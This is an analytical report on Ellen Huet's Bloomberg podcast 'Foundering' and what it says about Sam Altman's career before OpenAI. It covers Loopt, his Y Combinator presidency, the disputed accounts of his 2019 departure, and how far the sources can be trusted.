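# Sam Altman's Career Before OpenAI in Ellen Huet's Podcast "Foundering"

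## The podcast, its question and its sources

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. He was known in Silicon Valley long before ChatGPT made him famous elsewhere. He started a company at 19 and later ran Y Combinator, a firm that has funded many of the Valley's best-known startups. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but he returned to the job five days later.

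Bloomberg released a podcast series about him seven months later. Its reporter and host, Ellen Huet, writes features for Bloomberg News and Bloomberg Businessweek, mostly about startups and Silicon Valley culture. She also hosted the podcast's first season, about the office-rental company WeWork.

### The series

Each season of Bloomberg's *Foundering* follows one story from the technology industry. The OpenAI season is the fifth and runs to a little under three hours. A trailer came out on May 30, 2024, the first two episodes together on June 6, and the rest weekly until June 27. Huet's five episodes cover the following:

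- *OpenAI Part 1* (2024), June 6: Altman's rise, and the powerful people who lent him money and influence along the way.
- *OpenAI Part2* (2024), June 6: OpenAI's early years, Altman's power struggle with Elon Musk, and the company's retreat from its promises to be nonprofit and to share its work freely.
- *OpenAI Part 3* (2024), June 13: the employees who left OpenAI to found a rival, and the extreme hopes and fears that surround AI.
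- *OpenAI Part 4* (2024), June 20: Altman's proposals for ending poverty, next to the life of his estranged sister, Annie.
- *OpenAI Part 5* (2024), June 27: the firing and the return, along with older allegations of broken promises and manipulation.

Part 1 covers most of Altman's early career, and Part 2 has a short passage on how he left Y Combinator. Huet also told much of the same story elsewhere. Her Bloomberg Law article *Sam Altman Was Bending the World to His Will Long Before OpenAI* (2024), published the same day as Part 1, opens in 2005 with a phone-company manager taking a call from a founder he had never heard of. She discussed her reporting on another Bloomberg podcast, The Big Take, in *New Details About Sam Altman's Past and What They Mean for OpenAI* (2024). Outside Bloomberg, the technology critic Ed Zitron later interviewed her for his podcast Better Offline in *Sam Altman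 Is Dangerous To Silicon Valley* (Zitron, 2024), and Lily Jamali interviewed her on the radio in Marketplace's *The making of Sam Altman* (2024).

According to Bloomberg's description of Part 1, Huet looks at Altman's rise and his "penchant for forming close bonds with powerful Silicon ...". In Part 4, Huet recalls that she asked in the first episode whether listeners should trust Altman, and that Annie Altman described her brother there as domineering at home, even deciding that the family would have no Christmas trees. Huet made a more detailed case about his twenties in her interviews with Marketplace and Zitron. It includes her claim that Paul Graham, the programmer and essayist who co-founded Y Combinator, made Altman his favorite almost at once.

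Interview answers are also less exact than a script that several editors have reviewed. In Part 2, Huet quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Talking to Zitron a week later, she recalled that he had called it one of the most serious risks, which is a weaker claim. She was also unsure what year Altman started college. These slips are small, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact wording of an interview. The episode transcripts misspell names, including Huet's own (as "Hewitt"), and the one for Part 4 does not mark who is speaking, so the audio is a better source for any argument that depends on a particular phrase.

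### The career in dates

Fortune (2023) reports that Altman left Stanford University in 2005 to work on his first startup. The dates of his time at Y Combinator come from Jessica Livingston and Carolynn Levy's introduction of him on their podcast, The Social Radars. Livingston co-founded Y Combinator, and Levy was once Altman's lawyer.

- **2005:** Altman founds Loopt, which lets people share their location by phone, and joins Y Combinator's first group of startups.
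- **2012:** He sells Loopt.
- **2014:** He becomes president of Y Combinator.
- **2015:** He co-founds OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab, with Musk as its largest promised donor.
- **2018:** Musk leaves OpenAI. Altman becomes its chief executive soon afterwards.
- **2019:** Altman's presidency of Y Combinator ends. Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
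- **November 17, 2023:** The board fires Altman, and reverses the decision five days later.

Altman therefore held both jobs for a while, and was involved in OpenAI for years before he ran it. Huet says that in the early days he and Musk dropped in about once a week, while two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, led it day to day.

### Y Combinator and OpenAI's board

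Y Combinator takes in startups in groups called batches. It gives each company a small investment and a few months of advice in return for a stake. The first batch, in 2005, included the founders of Reddit and of what became the video site Twitch. Later batches produced Airbnb, Dropbox and the payments company Stripe.

The money is probably the least of what a founder gets from Y Combinator. Founders accepted into a batch also get introductions, and other investors can see that somebody with a good record liked the company. Many founders want to get in, and many investors want to hear early about the good ones, so both have reason to stay on friendly terms with whoever runs the firm. Huet told Zitron that one could call Y Combinator "kind of king of the startup world". She added that Altman was extremely well connected even before he took it over, so it is hard to say how much of his later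 influence came from the post.

OpenAI's board had the unusual power to remove the head of a booming company without consulting the people who funded it. In an ordinary startup, the shareholders choose most of the board. The founder is often one of the largest shareholders, and the investors usually have seats of their own. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, so its first staff had no prospect of getting rich from equity in it.

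That arrangement ran into trouble when the lab needed far more computing power than donations would buy. Altman then put a for-profit company underneath the nonprofit. The company could raise investment, with a cap on what investors could earn, and give employees equity, but the nonprofit's board stayed in control of both. Huet remarks that this "sounds a little unstable". By 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor but had no vote on who ran the company. The board then had six members, including Altman and Brockman. The other four, who made up a majority, fired Altman.

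Unlike most boards, OpenAI's had a duty to a nonprofit's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can think and solve problems as broadly as a person can) benefits all of humanity. If directors no longer believed what Altman, the chief executive, told them, they could reasonably think they were unable to fulfill that duty, however well the business was going. His honesty was therefore a question of governance, which it would not be at many companies.

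### The question

Huet put her question to Zitron as "Should we trust him?" She wanted listeners to ask this about a man who holds a great deal of power and whose own board had made serious allegations about him, and she tied it to a wider worry about what checks exist on companies like OpenAI and their leaders. She described the series to Marketplace as "a nuanced character study". When asked at a Bloomberg conference in 2023 why people should trust him, Altman replied, "You shouldn't", and added that no one company or person should have that much trust if the technology keeps getting more powerful.

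Huet makes two recurring claims in addressing the question. The first, which this report calls the alliance pattern, is that Altman rose by winning the support of people more powerful than he was: Graham first, then the investor Peter Thiel, Musk, and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella. The second, the candor pattern, is that his actions often don't match his words. Huet told Marketplace that the last episode concludes that Altman is "slippery", meaning that he says uplifting, earnest-sounding things that turn out to be less simple in practice.

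Whether Altman got ahead by befriending powerful people is a separate question from whether he was deceptive. Many people get ahead through such friendships without deceiving anyone, so evidence of Altman's alliances does little to show whether the board was right to distrust him.

The series also began with a view of Altman. The text for its trailer, Bloomberg's *The OpenAI Story*, introduces him as "dogged by persistent allegations of being manipulative, deceitful, and power hungry". This is a fair report of what people had alleged, but it will affect how listeners who start there hear the stories about a 19-year-old founder. Huet herself was more measured than some of the people she talked to. When Zitron, who calls Altman a con artist, suggested to her that Altman was barely technical, she said this was probably unfair and that she believed the many people who had told her how smart he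 is.

### Her evidence

According to The Big Take, Huet spent months talking to people who know Altman, including big investors and some of his mentors. How listeners can use what these people told her depends a lot on the kind of source.

Some sources speak under their own names. The manager who took that call in 2005 was Lowell Winer, then head of business development at the wireless brand Boost Mobile. According to Bloomberg Law, he witnessed Altman's first months as a founder directly. Zitron, in *Silicon Valley's False Prophet*, quotes another named source from the same article, John Coogan, who called Altman "the Michael Jordan of listening". Huet's sources on OpenAI's beginnings include Pieter Abbeel, a researcher there in its first two years, and Reid Hoffman, an early donor. Listeners can look up who these people are, whether they were in a position to know, and what they stand to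 gain. For instance, Hoffman defends the Microsoft deal in Part 2, and Huet tells her listeners that he sat on the boards of both companies when they made it. But nobody can check how well a witness remembers a phone call from nineteen years ago.

Huet says more about how she tested Annie Altman's account than about how she tested any other. She went through emails and documents, visited places where Annie had lived and met people who had lived with her. She also admits that she sometimes doubted "some unrelated things" Annie told her, and this candor should make the parts Huet did corroborate more credible. But Annie's evidence is about the family and money, so it has little bearing on how her brother ran a startup or an investment firm.

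Other people spoke to Huet on condition that she not name them. One, who has known Altman since he was younger, told her that "his superpower is figuring out who's in charge" and then charming that person into helping him, which illustrates the alliance pattern. Huet didn't identify the source any further when she repeated the line to Zitron, so a listener cannot tell whether it came from an admirer or from someone with a grudge. The best available test is whether reporters elsewhere, with sources of their own, arrive at the same story, though the same person may have spoken to both newsrooms. Anonymity is a bigger problem for the candor pattern, because who invested in whom and who appointed whom are mostly matters of record, whereas the evidence that somebody misled a colleague in private is usually the colleague's word. Huet's account of why Altman left Y Combinator matters a good deal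 to both patterns, and in Part 2 she bases it on "a source".

Huet also had off-the-record conversations, which a reporter agrees not to publish at all. She gave Zitron only her general impression of them: people tend to find Altman's achievements impressive, and a number of them have complaints that they will share privately but not in public, because "the risk calculus is not worth it". Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire him, had said publicly in the preceding weeks that people were afraid to speak up, which gives Huet's impression some support. But there is very little detail to evaluate, since we don't know how many people complained, what they complained about, or whether the complaints date from Loopt, Y Combinator or OpenAI. We also can't tell from Huet's summary whether so few critics came forward because they were afraid or because there are few serious critics.

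Recordings are the easiest sources to verify, because anyone can find the originals and hear what came before and after each clip. Altman has been giving talks and interviews for almost two decades, and Huet told Marketplace that she and her colleagues listened to many of them to hear how he had changed. Part 2 alone has clips of him before Congress, on ABC, on Lex Fridman's podcast and at a talk in Munich. For the early years, according to Zitron, Huet also found an old podcast in which Emmett Shear, a founder from the same Y Combinator batch, recalled his surprise at a deal Altman had closed. Huet selects the clips and comments on them, however. In Munich, Altman asked his audience how many of them would like OpenAI to release a future model openly, then told them it wasn't going to. Huet says that he "sounds pretty arrogant here". Perhaps he does, but another listener might think he was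 being unusually blunt about an unpopular decision.

Finally, Huet draws on other Bloomberg journalists. Ashlee Vance, who wrote a biography of Musk, explains in Part 2 how Musk behaves when he wants control of a company, and reasons that the turmoil at OpenAI "must have been quite drastic" for him to lose. This is a guess, though Vance is well placed to make it. Huet relies on Bloomberg's own estimate of Altman's wealth when she tells Zitron that Altman is a billionaire, though she could also point to other published lists.

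Huet gives the people she reports on some space to reply. An OpenAI spokesperson told her, about the company's changing idea of openness, that "our mission has remained the same, but our tactics have had to change". For Part 4, Huet approached Altman, his brothers and their mother. The mother replied with a statement that the family loves Altman's sister, Annie, and has offered her financial support over the years. Altman's side of one disputed conversation with Annie comes only from "a person close to Sam", who says that he remembers it differently. This source is anonymous, as are some of Altman's critics, which makes their accounts hard to assess.

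## Loopt and the backing of powerful investors, 2005 to 2014

Altman began Loopt, his location-sharing app, as a sophomore at Stanford, where he also worked in an AI lab. He told Livingston and Levy that the project would never have become a company without Y Combinator. The interview was friendly, as Livingston is Paul Graham's wife and both women had known Altman for nearly twenty years, but he gave them a lot of the detail they asked for about 2005.

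### Joining the first batch

Altman heard about Y Combinator from Blake Ross, one of the creators of the Firefox browser, who lived in his dorm. He flew overnight to Cambridge, Massachusetts, slept for a while on a friend's couch, and went to the interview alone with a demo. It lasted 40 minutes and was mostly brainstorming. Graham phoned him during dinner that evening to offer funding, which made Loopt one of eight companies in the batch.

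Altman said yes at once and cancelled a summer internship at Goldman Sachs. His friends thought this was crazy. He says it didn't feel risky because he expected the company to fail by the end of the summer, and then he would go back to college having learned something.

Livingston admitted in the interview that the young Altman never told Graham "I'm a sophomore and I'm coming", as a famous story has it. She had seen his email, in which he politely mentioned that he was a sophomore in case some applications had got mixed up. The correction is minor, but many of the stories about Altman at 19 come from the same few people at Y Combinator, and this one made him sound much bolder than he was.

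### What became of the company

Before the iPhone, phone carriers had a lot of control over what software ran on their customers' phones, so Loopt needed deals with them to reach many people. Graham told Altman early on that he would have to get good at business, not just write software. Altman recalls being "eager to please" and ready to do whatever the adults told him, and he says business then came easily to him. Livingston remembers him going to meet a carrier's chief executive in the Midwest when he was too young to rent a car. Altman also raised money from Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm.

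Loopt's best moment was probably in 2008, when Apple opened its App Store and Altman demonstrated the app on stage. The demonstration followed two weeks of work on Apple's campus and an audition in front of Steve Jobs, in a theater so dark that Altman could see only the light reflecting off Jobs's glasses. Apple picked Loopt even though Altman, by his own account, froze, got his script wrong, and froze again at the end. He said he later emailed an apology to the woman who had helped him prepare.

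The carriers remained a burden. Levy, who attended Loopt's board meetings, found the updates about them so dull that she would look at Altman instead, and she thought he looked very stressed. He told her that he was probably stressed but also "incredibly bored". He concluded that he should never again build a company that sells to a few others with "total control over your destiny".

The App Store let Loopt and all its competitors bypass the carriers. According to Dead Startups, an anonymous website about failed companies, rivals with more money and larger networks of users copied Loopt's main feature, and most of Loopt's four to five million registered users did little with the app. Green Dot, which sells prepaid debit cards, bought the company in March 2012 for $43.4 million.

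RocaNews' *Is Sam Altman Playing Us?* gives the same sale price, and Warner, in *Sam Altman on Y Combinator, Loopt & Work Habits*, introduced Altman as having sold Loopt for a reported $43 million. Sources differ on how much investors had put in. RocaNews says about $30 million, and Dead Startups says $39.1 million. The sale therefore returned between $1.11 and $1.45 for each dollar invested, in some cases after several years. Venture capitalists expect many of their companies to fail and rely on a few to return many times the investment, so this was a poor result for them even if they got their money back.

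It was probably a poor result for the staff too. Startup investors usually have the right to recover their money before anyone else gets paid. If Loopt's investors had that right, only about $4 million to $13 million was left for the founders and employees to share. Altman's share may have been a lot of money for someone in his twenties, but it can't explain how he became a billionaire.

Huet told Zitron that the startup "didn't really work", and Altman doesn't seem to disagree. In Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer called Loopt a failed startup and its sale an "acquihire", a purchase made mainly to get the employees. Altman disputed neither description and said he was "sort of unhappy obviously" with how things had gone.

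### Graham, Stripe and Thiel

Two years after that sale, Altman was running Y Combinator. Huet's explanation is the alliance pattern, and her account of it begins with Graham.

Huet describes Graham's essays on how to build a startup as "almost like a startup bible" for would-be founders, and Altman often appeared in them. Graham wrote that within three minutes of meeting Altman, he had thought that this must be what Bill Gates was like at 19. In 2008 he wrote that if you dropped Altman on an island of cannibals and came back in five years, "he'd be the king". He also said that he asked himself what Steve Jobs would do when he had questions about design, and what Altman would do when they were about strategy or ambition.

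This praise went well beyond anything Loopt had achieved. Graham's firm owned part of the company, so he had some financial reason to praise its founder. But that was true of every company he funded, and he didn't compare all of their founders to Gates, so he probably meant it. It is less clear whether he entirely meant it as a compliment when he said that Altman is "extremely good at becoming powerful".

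Besides praising Altman, Graham offered to split an early investment in Stripe with him. Graham had the chance to be one of the company's first investors, at $30,000 for 4% of the business, and Altman put in $15,000 for 2%. Altman has since called it one of his best angel investments (small personal stakes in very young companies).

Those terms valued Stripe at $750,000. Investors have since valued it in the tens of billions. Later funding rounds dilute early shareholders, so Altman's 2% will have shrunk. If it had halved, for example, and Stripe were worth $50 billion, his stake would be worth $500 million, more than eleven times what Green Dot paid for Loopt.

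Zitron wondered where Altman had found $15,000 while he was still working at Loopt. Huet said she didn't know, but guessed that it wasn't hard for him. She is surely right, since plenty of people in Silicon Valley had $15,000. Any of them would have made the same return on the same investment, but they didn't have a friend with a place in the deal.

Huet says that Peter Thiel then gave Altman millions of dollars to start investing, some time before Altman took over Y Combinator. She doesn't describe the terms. People who invest other people's money usually keep around a fifth of the profits, so a manager who picks well can get rich without starting with much. If Thiel's money came on similar terms, Altman could make much larger investments than his share of the Loopt sale would have allowed.

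Loopt's modest exit mattered less than one might expect. Huet attributes Altman's wealth to his early angel investments, not to OpenAI, and Altman's investment in Stripe depended on his being around when the opportunity came up rather than on Loopt's success. Loopt's office was very close to Y Combinator's, many of his friends were founders there, and he told Stratechery that he spent a lot of his time talking to Graham and Livingston.

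Altman's standing grew in much the same way. Livingston says she and her partners always put him in charge of teaching later batches how to raise money. He became a part-time partner at Y Combinator in 2011, while still running Loopt. Founders who went through the program in those years would have known him mainly for being good at fundraising, and that reputation didn't suffer much when Loopt sold for a disappointing price.

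Huet told Marketplace that the praise, the investments and eventually the presidency were "all" due to Altman's relationship with Graham. This seems too strong. The Boost Mobile manager who took Altman's call in 2005 had never heard of him, and Jobs had no obvious reason to do him a favor. Both were willing to hear him out, which suggests that Altman could win people over before he had powerful friends to vouch for him. More plausibly, Graham noticed a real ability early, and his friendship then increased the rewards for it. The Stripe stake is the best evidence for Huet's version, because accepting half of somebody else's deal took no ability.

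Huet calls these relationships "strategic", which implies that Altman chose them for what they could do for him. That may be true of Thiel, and later of Musk and Nadella, but it fits Graham less well. Huet says that Y Combinator "wasn't anything" when Altman joined it. Graham already had a devoted following as an essayist, but Altman could hardly have known that he would become one of the most influential people in the industry.

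Asked whether his seven years at Loopt had really been preparation for Y Combinator, Altman said they had "in some respect", but not intentionally. He said he had been proud not to be an investor and had at first resisted Graham's suggestion that he come and work at Y Combinator. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a biography of Altman, seems to see those years a little differently. According to the summary of an interview with her, *Silicon Valley Kingmaker*, he learned at Loopt that his real talent was for investing and spotting trends, not coding. Both accounts can be right, since people sometimes learn that they are good at a job they don't want. But Altman has an obvious reason to prefer the account in which he didn't plan his path.

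### His skill with people

One acquaintance described Altman's "superpower" as working out who is in charge and then charming them. Huet says many people told her they had called Altman with a problem, talked for five minutes, and hung up with it solved, because he knew exactly whom to call. She describes him as very social, helpful and efficient.

These stories make Altman's pattern of alliances look less one-sided than it does in summary. He was making powerful friends, but he was also doing favors for a large number of people, many of whom presumably had less influence than he did. This is a normal way to become well connected. It helps explain why so many people were glad to see him succeed, and it would also leave a lot of people owing him favors.

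Huet rejected Zitron's description of Altman as "non-technical", saying that he has training as an engineer and that she was sure he could build a lot of things. In her view, he stands out for making deals and finding the right person to help with whatever he is trying to do. She added that one could call these very good skills for building a big company.

The known facts about Loopt support her view. Altman was a computer science student who had been working in an AI lab, and he brought a demo of software he was building to his Y Combinator interview and was accepted. This doesn't make him an exceptional programmer, and neither Huet nor Hagey suggests that he was one, but "non-technical" is an odd description of him.

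### The complaints from Loopt's staff

In December 2023, a month after OpenAI's board fired Altman, The Wall Street Journal published the first detailed report that senior employees at Loopt had twice asked its board to fire him. They described his behavior as deceptive and chaotic, and complained in part that he kept working on side projects while the company was in disarray. The board kept him both times, and he stayed in charge until Loopt was sold.

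The complaints had been public for almost six months when *Foundering* came out. Bloomberg's description of Part 1, in which Huet covers these years, does not mention them, but it is only a few sentences long, so the omission is weak evidence about what the episode contains. When Zitron interviewed Huet, he said that two executives had tried to get Altman fired from Loopt. The Journal's account was somewhat different: a group of employees had gone to the board twice. Zitron brought this up in the middle of a long question about how technical Altman is, and Huet answered the part about technical ability.

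Hagey's 2025 biography, *The Optimist*, gives a more specific reason for one attempt to remove Altman. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he narrowly escaped being ousted over allegations that in 2009 he helped former colleagues illegally reverse-engineer a competitor's code. This is a much more serious charge than neglecting the company. The alleged work might also have been one of the side projects the employees were complaining about, in which case the newspaper and the book describe the same dispute. It remains an allegation, and Hagey works for the newspaper that broke the original story, so her book is not fully independent confirmation.

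The New Yorker returned to Loopt in April 2026, in a 16,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They discussed it on a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). According to Aiello's (2026) summary, *‘He’s Unconstrained by Truth.’*, former employees said that Altman was generally liked and inspired loyalty but tended to exaggerate. Like the Journal, the article reports that employees twice asked for his removal, and it adds that he had a vocal supporter on the board. Tom’s Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’* notes that Farrow and Marantz use the Loopt material as context for later concerns about his leadership, not as a verdict on him.

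The complaints carry some weight because employees rarely ask a board to remove a founder, since they are likely to lose their jobs if they fail, and these employees asked twice. But Altman was in his early twenties, had never run anything, and was in charge of a company that struggled for most of its life, so it was likely that someone would think he was doing it badly. The reporting also dates from after the OpenAI firing, when journalists were looking for precedents and former colleagues had a new reason to see their old disputes as part of something larger. Helen Toner was among those who later cited Loopt to explain why OpenAI's board had fired him.

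The trouble is relevant to the candor pattern only to the extent that it involved dishonesty. Chaos and side projects are failures of management, but a chief executive can allow both without misleading anyone. Exaggeration is more relevant. Founders often exaggerate to investors and customers, but it would be much worse if Altman had exaggerated to his own staff or board about how the company was doing. The word "deceptive" suggests that some employees thought he had. None of these accounts identifies a specific false statement, who heard it, and what they did because of it.

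The complaints fit the alliance pattern better, because senior people who worked under Altman wanted him out, at least one person above him argued for keeping him, and he kept his job.

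## The Y Combinator presidency and the dispute over how it ended, 2014 to 2019

Graham stopped running Y Combinator in 2014, and he and Livingston asked Altman, then 28, to take over as president. Huet told Zitron that Graham said he considered nobody else.

Altman told Stratechery that he wanted "an operational job of some sort" and that Graham overcame his reluctance by arguing that running Y Combinator is closer to running a company than to being an investor. He now thinks it was the best job in tech at the time.

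### What the job gave him

Livingston once photographed Altman's calendar because she thought it was insane. On April 1, 2015, he had meetings with Musk, Apple's chief executive Tim Cook, Google's co-founder Larry Page and the venture capitalist John Doerr. When she reminded him of this on the podcast, he told her and Levy that he had probably been trying to set up OpenAI. The presidency and the friends he already had could get him a meeting with almost anyone in the industry, but he said it was still "shockingly hard to actually raise money".

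The job also gave him some power over other investors. Altman says he spent a shocking amount of his time fighting startups' investors on the startups' behalf, and found it the most emotionally taxing part of the work. The investors disliked him for it but usually backed down, because he had "this hammer of the whole YC community". Parker Conrad, founder of the software companies Zenefits and Rippling, has named Altman as one of his biggest supporters in one such fight, during which Altman went to see the investor Marc Andreessen. Reporters looking into Altman's past would therefore naturally call both founders who owed him favors and investors with reason to hold a grudge.

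Altman kept investing for himself during these years. In Part 4, Huet reports that his brothers Jack and Max helped him run a fund with Thiel's money, and that Y Combinator funded Jack's software company while Altman was in charge. The Washington Post reported on November 22, 2023 that Altman used a fund he had created with Jack to invest in startups he discovered through Y Combinator. Gulf News also ran the article, under the title *Sam Altman's polarizing past hints at OpenAI board's reason for firing him*.

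This is a conflict of interest, because a president who owns shares in only some of the firm's startups has a reason to favor those. But the Post also reports that other founders did the same and that Y Combinator later limited the practice, so Altman was probably not breaking any rule.

### What he did with Y Combinator

Altman looked for good startups instead of waiting for them to apply. Livingston says that she and Graham had never made a concerted effort to do this because they could barely keep up with the applications. Altman particularly wanted "hard tech", meaning companies that depend on difficult science or engineering, and Y Combinator began to fund supersonic aircraft, nuclear fission and synthetic biology. To find a fusion company, he visited all four private ones. He liked Helion best, and it joined the summer 2014 batch. Huet says he has since invested "a ton of money" in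 it.

Keith Rabois, a venture capitalist, told the Post that Altman was probably one of the five best people in Silicon Valley at spotting who was destined for greatness. Rabois is a friend whose wedding Altman officiated, but other people also told the Post they had watched Altman take up unknown founders and change their careers with a few introductions.

He also wanted Y Combinator to support research, which is how OpenAI started there. Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, says an offshoot called YC Research provided OpenAI's seed funding in 2016. Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI was at first "one of six YC research projects" and one of hundreds of companies he was spending time on, and that he gradually became obsessed with it.

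In 2016, Y Combinator began a study of universal basic income, a policy of giving everyone regular cash payments to spend as they like, whether or not they work. The study started in Oakland and eventually paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month. Both the study and Altman later left Y Combinator, and OpenAI now funds the study.

Huet is wary of the basic income study. She points out in Part 4 that Altman is offering to fix a problem his own technology may create, through systems he would oversee, which requires the public to trust him a great deal. That worry is fair for his later plans but less so for the study. In 2016 OpenAI was a small lab with no product, and nobody there was about to put large numbers of people out of work. Paying people and seeing what happens is also a sensible way to test whether a basic income is a good idea.

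### The competing accounts of his departure

The main public accounts of how Altman's presidency ended in 2019 are, in order:

- **November 2023:** The Post reports that Graham flew from the United Kingdom to San Francisco to remove Altman, out of concern that he put his own interests ahead of the organization's. It attributes this to three people, whom it doesn't name. Graham did not respond to its request for comment.
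- **May 30, 2024:** Graham writes on X that Y Combinator did not fire Altman. When OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive, Livingston told him that if he was going to work there full-time, they should find someone else to run Y Combinator. He agreed. Graham says they would have been just as happy for him to find OpenAI another chief executive and stay.
- **June 6, 2024:** Huet says in Part 2 that Graham flew in from the UK to ask Altman in person to step down.
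- **April 2026:** Farrow and Marantz report in The New Yorker that by 2018 several partners (the people who advise Y Combinator's startups) had complained to Graham about Altman. Graham and Livingston then had a frank talk with Altman, who agreed to leave but, as Graham told people, resisted in practice. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man When He* (2026) quotes the passage along with Graham's response, which is that they did not remove Altman because partners distrusted him, and that he finds it annoying to read false accounts of his own actions.

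Altman has always denied that Y Combinator fired him, including in recent depositions, and he told The New Yorker that he did not resist leaving. He and Livingston could easily have told the story on her podcast in March 2025, but neither brought it up. Levy asked for his fondest memories of the job, and then Livingston moved on to OpenAI. This is a pity, because if Graham is right, Livingston was the one who told Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI.

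### Huet's version

Huet covers the departure in a few sentences. She says that as OpenAI took up more of Altman's attention, some of Y Combinator's leaders began to grumble that he was spread too thin, was trying to expand too fast, and put his own interests above the firm's. She cites "a source" for Graham's flight. She then says, without citing anyone, that Graham had lost confidence in Altman but didn't want public drama, so "Sam was ushered out and they kept the backstory quiet".

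She doesn't say that Y Combinator fired him or that he lied to anyone there. She also doesn't mention the statement Graham had posted a week earlier. The episode may have been finished by then, but the omission matters because listeners hear what Graham did and felt, from a source they can't identify, and don't learn that Graham had just published a different version under his own name.

Eight days after the episode came out, Zitron told Huet that Altman "got fired from y Combinator". She neither confirmed nor disputed this, but he said it in the same long question as his remark about Loopt, so her silence is weak evidence either way. Earlier in the interview, she had said that Graham and Altman were close and that she was sure they still are in many ways. This is a little hard to reconcile with Graham having lost confidence in him, although people sometimes stay friends with someone they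 no longer want to work with.

### Whether Y Combinator fired him

Although the accounts differ over the word "fired," they agree that OpenAI was taking up Altman's time, that Y Combinator's founders raised the matter with him, and that he gave up the presidency. Even Graham doesn't claim that Altman came to them and asked to leave. It may not matter much whether Graham or Livingston spoke to Altman. Farrow and Marantz report that both did, and Graham's statement could still be true if he flew in from the UK.

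The accounts differ mainly on whether Altman had a choice. Graham says Altman could have kept Y Combinator by giving up OpenAI, whereas Huet and the Post say he was simply asked to leave. The two versions are partly compatible, because offering Altman the choice may have been little different from asking him to go. He was obsessed with OpenAI, so anyone who asked him to pick one of the two jobs could have guessed that he would leave Y Combinator.

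Graham's remarks aren't entirely consistent. Before the 2024 statement, he told a reporter that if anyone fired Altman it was Livingston, but that "fired" was the wrong word because Altman had agreed immediately. He later told The New Yorker that the founders had no legal power to fire anyone, and that "All we could do was apply moral pressure." If Altman agreed immediately, they had no need to pressure him, though Graham may have meant only that pressure was the most they could have used.

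The best evidence that Altman resisted is a series of documents. In May 2019 Y Combinator announced its new president in a blog post, with a note that Altman was "transitioning to Chairman". A few months later somebody edited the note to say that he had stepped away from any formal position, and later deleted it. A filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, still listed him as chairman in 2021. Altman says he didn't know about the filing until much later, and the listing could easily be a clerical error. The edits are harder to dismiss, since they show that the announced plan for him to stay on as chairman fell through, though not who changed the plan or why.

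The founders probably pushed Altman to decide between Y Combinator and OpenAI, expected him to choose OpenAI, and were content when he did. "Fired" therefore seems too strong, while "left to focus on OpenAI" seems to understate the pressure on him.

If so, Altman can truthfully testify that Y Combinator never fired him while leaving out that some of his colleagues wanted him gone. This would be a mild example of what Huet calls slipperiness, because few people volunteer that sort of thing about a former job. If Huet is right that "they kept the backstory quiet", Y Combinator's founders left it out too.

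### What his colleagues objected to

It matters more what the complaint was, because absence, self-interest and dishonesty would mean very different things for how far to trust him.

The complaint about Altman's absence is the least damaging. The Post's sources say it annoyed his peers and some of the startups he was supposed to be helping. They had a right to be annoyed that he had taken on too much, but his work at OpenAI was public, so he wasn't deceiving them.

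The accusation of self-interest is more serious, since the head of an organization is supposed to put the organization first. But one of the Post's sources said that OpenAI was the largest of Altman's competing priorities, and that he saw it as his life's mission. OpenAI was a nonprofit for most of this period, so his case differed from the ordinary one of an executive who neglects his job to get rich.

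Altman has also said that he has no equity in OpenAI. In December 2023 the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus, whom Gruber quotes, called this only half the truth because Altman owned part of Y Combinator, which owned part of OpenAI. Marcus thought he should have disclosed this. This is better evidence for a pattern of lacking candor than most of what people have said about Altman's departure from Y Combinator, because it concerns a specific public statement and a fact he must have known. The indirect stake was probably small next to the rest of his wealth, so he may not have thought of it, but people who heard him say he had no equity would reasonably have concluded that he had nothing to gain.

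Only Farrow and Marantz attribute Altman's departure to dishonesty. They write that Graham has said privately that Altman was removed because the partners mistrusted him, and that he once told colleagues "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Their account is based on interviews with several of the firm's founders and partners, and on documents from the time. They also report that Aaron Swartz, a programmer in the same first batch as Altman, warned friends not long before his death in 2013 that Altman could never be trusted. He gave this warning years before anyone had a reason to reinterpret Altman's past in light of OpenAI, but the report relies on his friends' memories, and the warning was an opinion of Altman's character that didn't identify a particular lie.

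Graham remembers the remark about lying differently. He says that after Altman resigned, a partner told Graham that he and some others had been unhappy with how Altman ran the firm. Graham replied that Altman had told him all the partners were happy, so Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us". He adds that Altman's successor told him the same thing and was also wrong, because no president wants to admit, or even see, that the partners are unhappy.

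If that was the whole conversation, it is much weaker evidence of dishonesty than the line in The New Yorker, but Altman still misinformed his superiors about what his subordinates thought, whether or not he believed what he said.

Graham's account also conflicts with The New Yorker's on dates. He implies that he didn't know the partners were unhappy until after Altman had resigned, in which case their unhappiness can't be why he wanted Altman to choose. Farrow and Marantz say that partners were complaining to Graham by 2018, before OpenAI announced the for-profit company that, in his telling, started the conversation. The New Yorker has more sources and some documents, while Graham is describing his own actions under his own name. I doubt that several partners would all misremember whether they had complained to him, but he could easily be off by a year about when he heard.

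Graham also has money at stake. Gruber reports, from an unnamed person who knows several OpenAI investors, that Y Combinator owns about 0.6% of OpenAI. That was worth over $5 billion at OpenAI's May 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Gruber concludes that Graham personally has billions of dollars at stake, but he doesn't say how much of Y Combinator's holding belongs to Graham. Graham would need about 40% of it to have even $2 billion. A much smaller share could still be a reason for journalists to mention it when they quote him on Altman's character.

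Gruber also notices that Graham, in all his posts about the departure, has never plainly said that Altman is honest. Graham says he is only correcting false claims about his own actions, not defending Altman, so he may not have seen a reason to say it. But he was replying to an article with a headline about whether Altman can be trusted, and he has known Altman since Altman was 19.

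## From the earlier career to the 2023 firing

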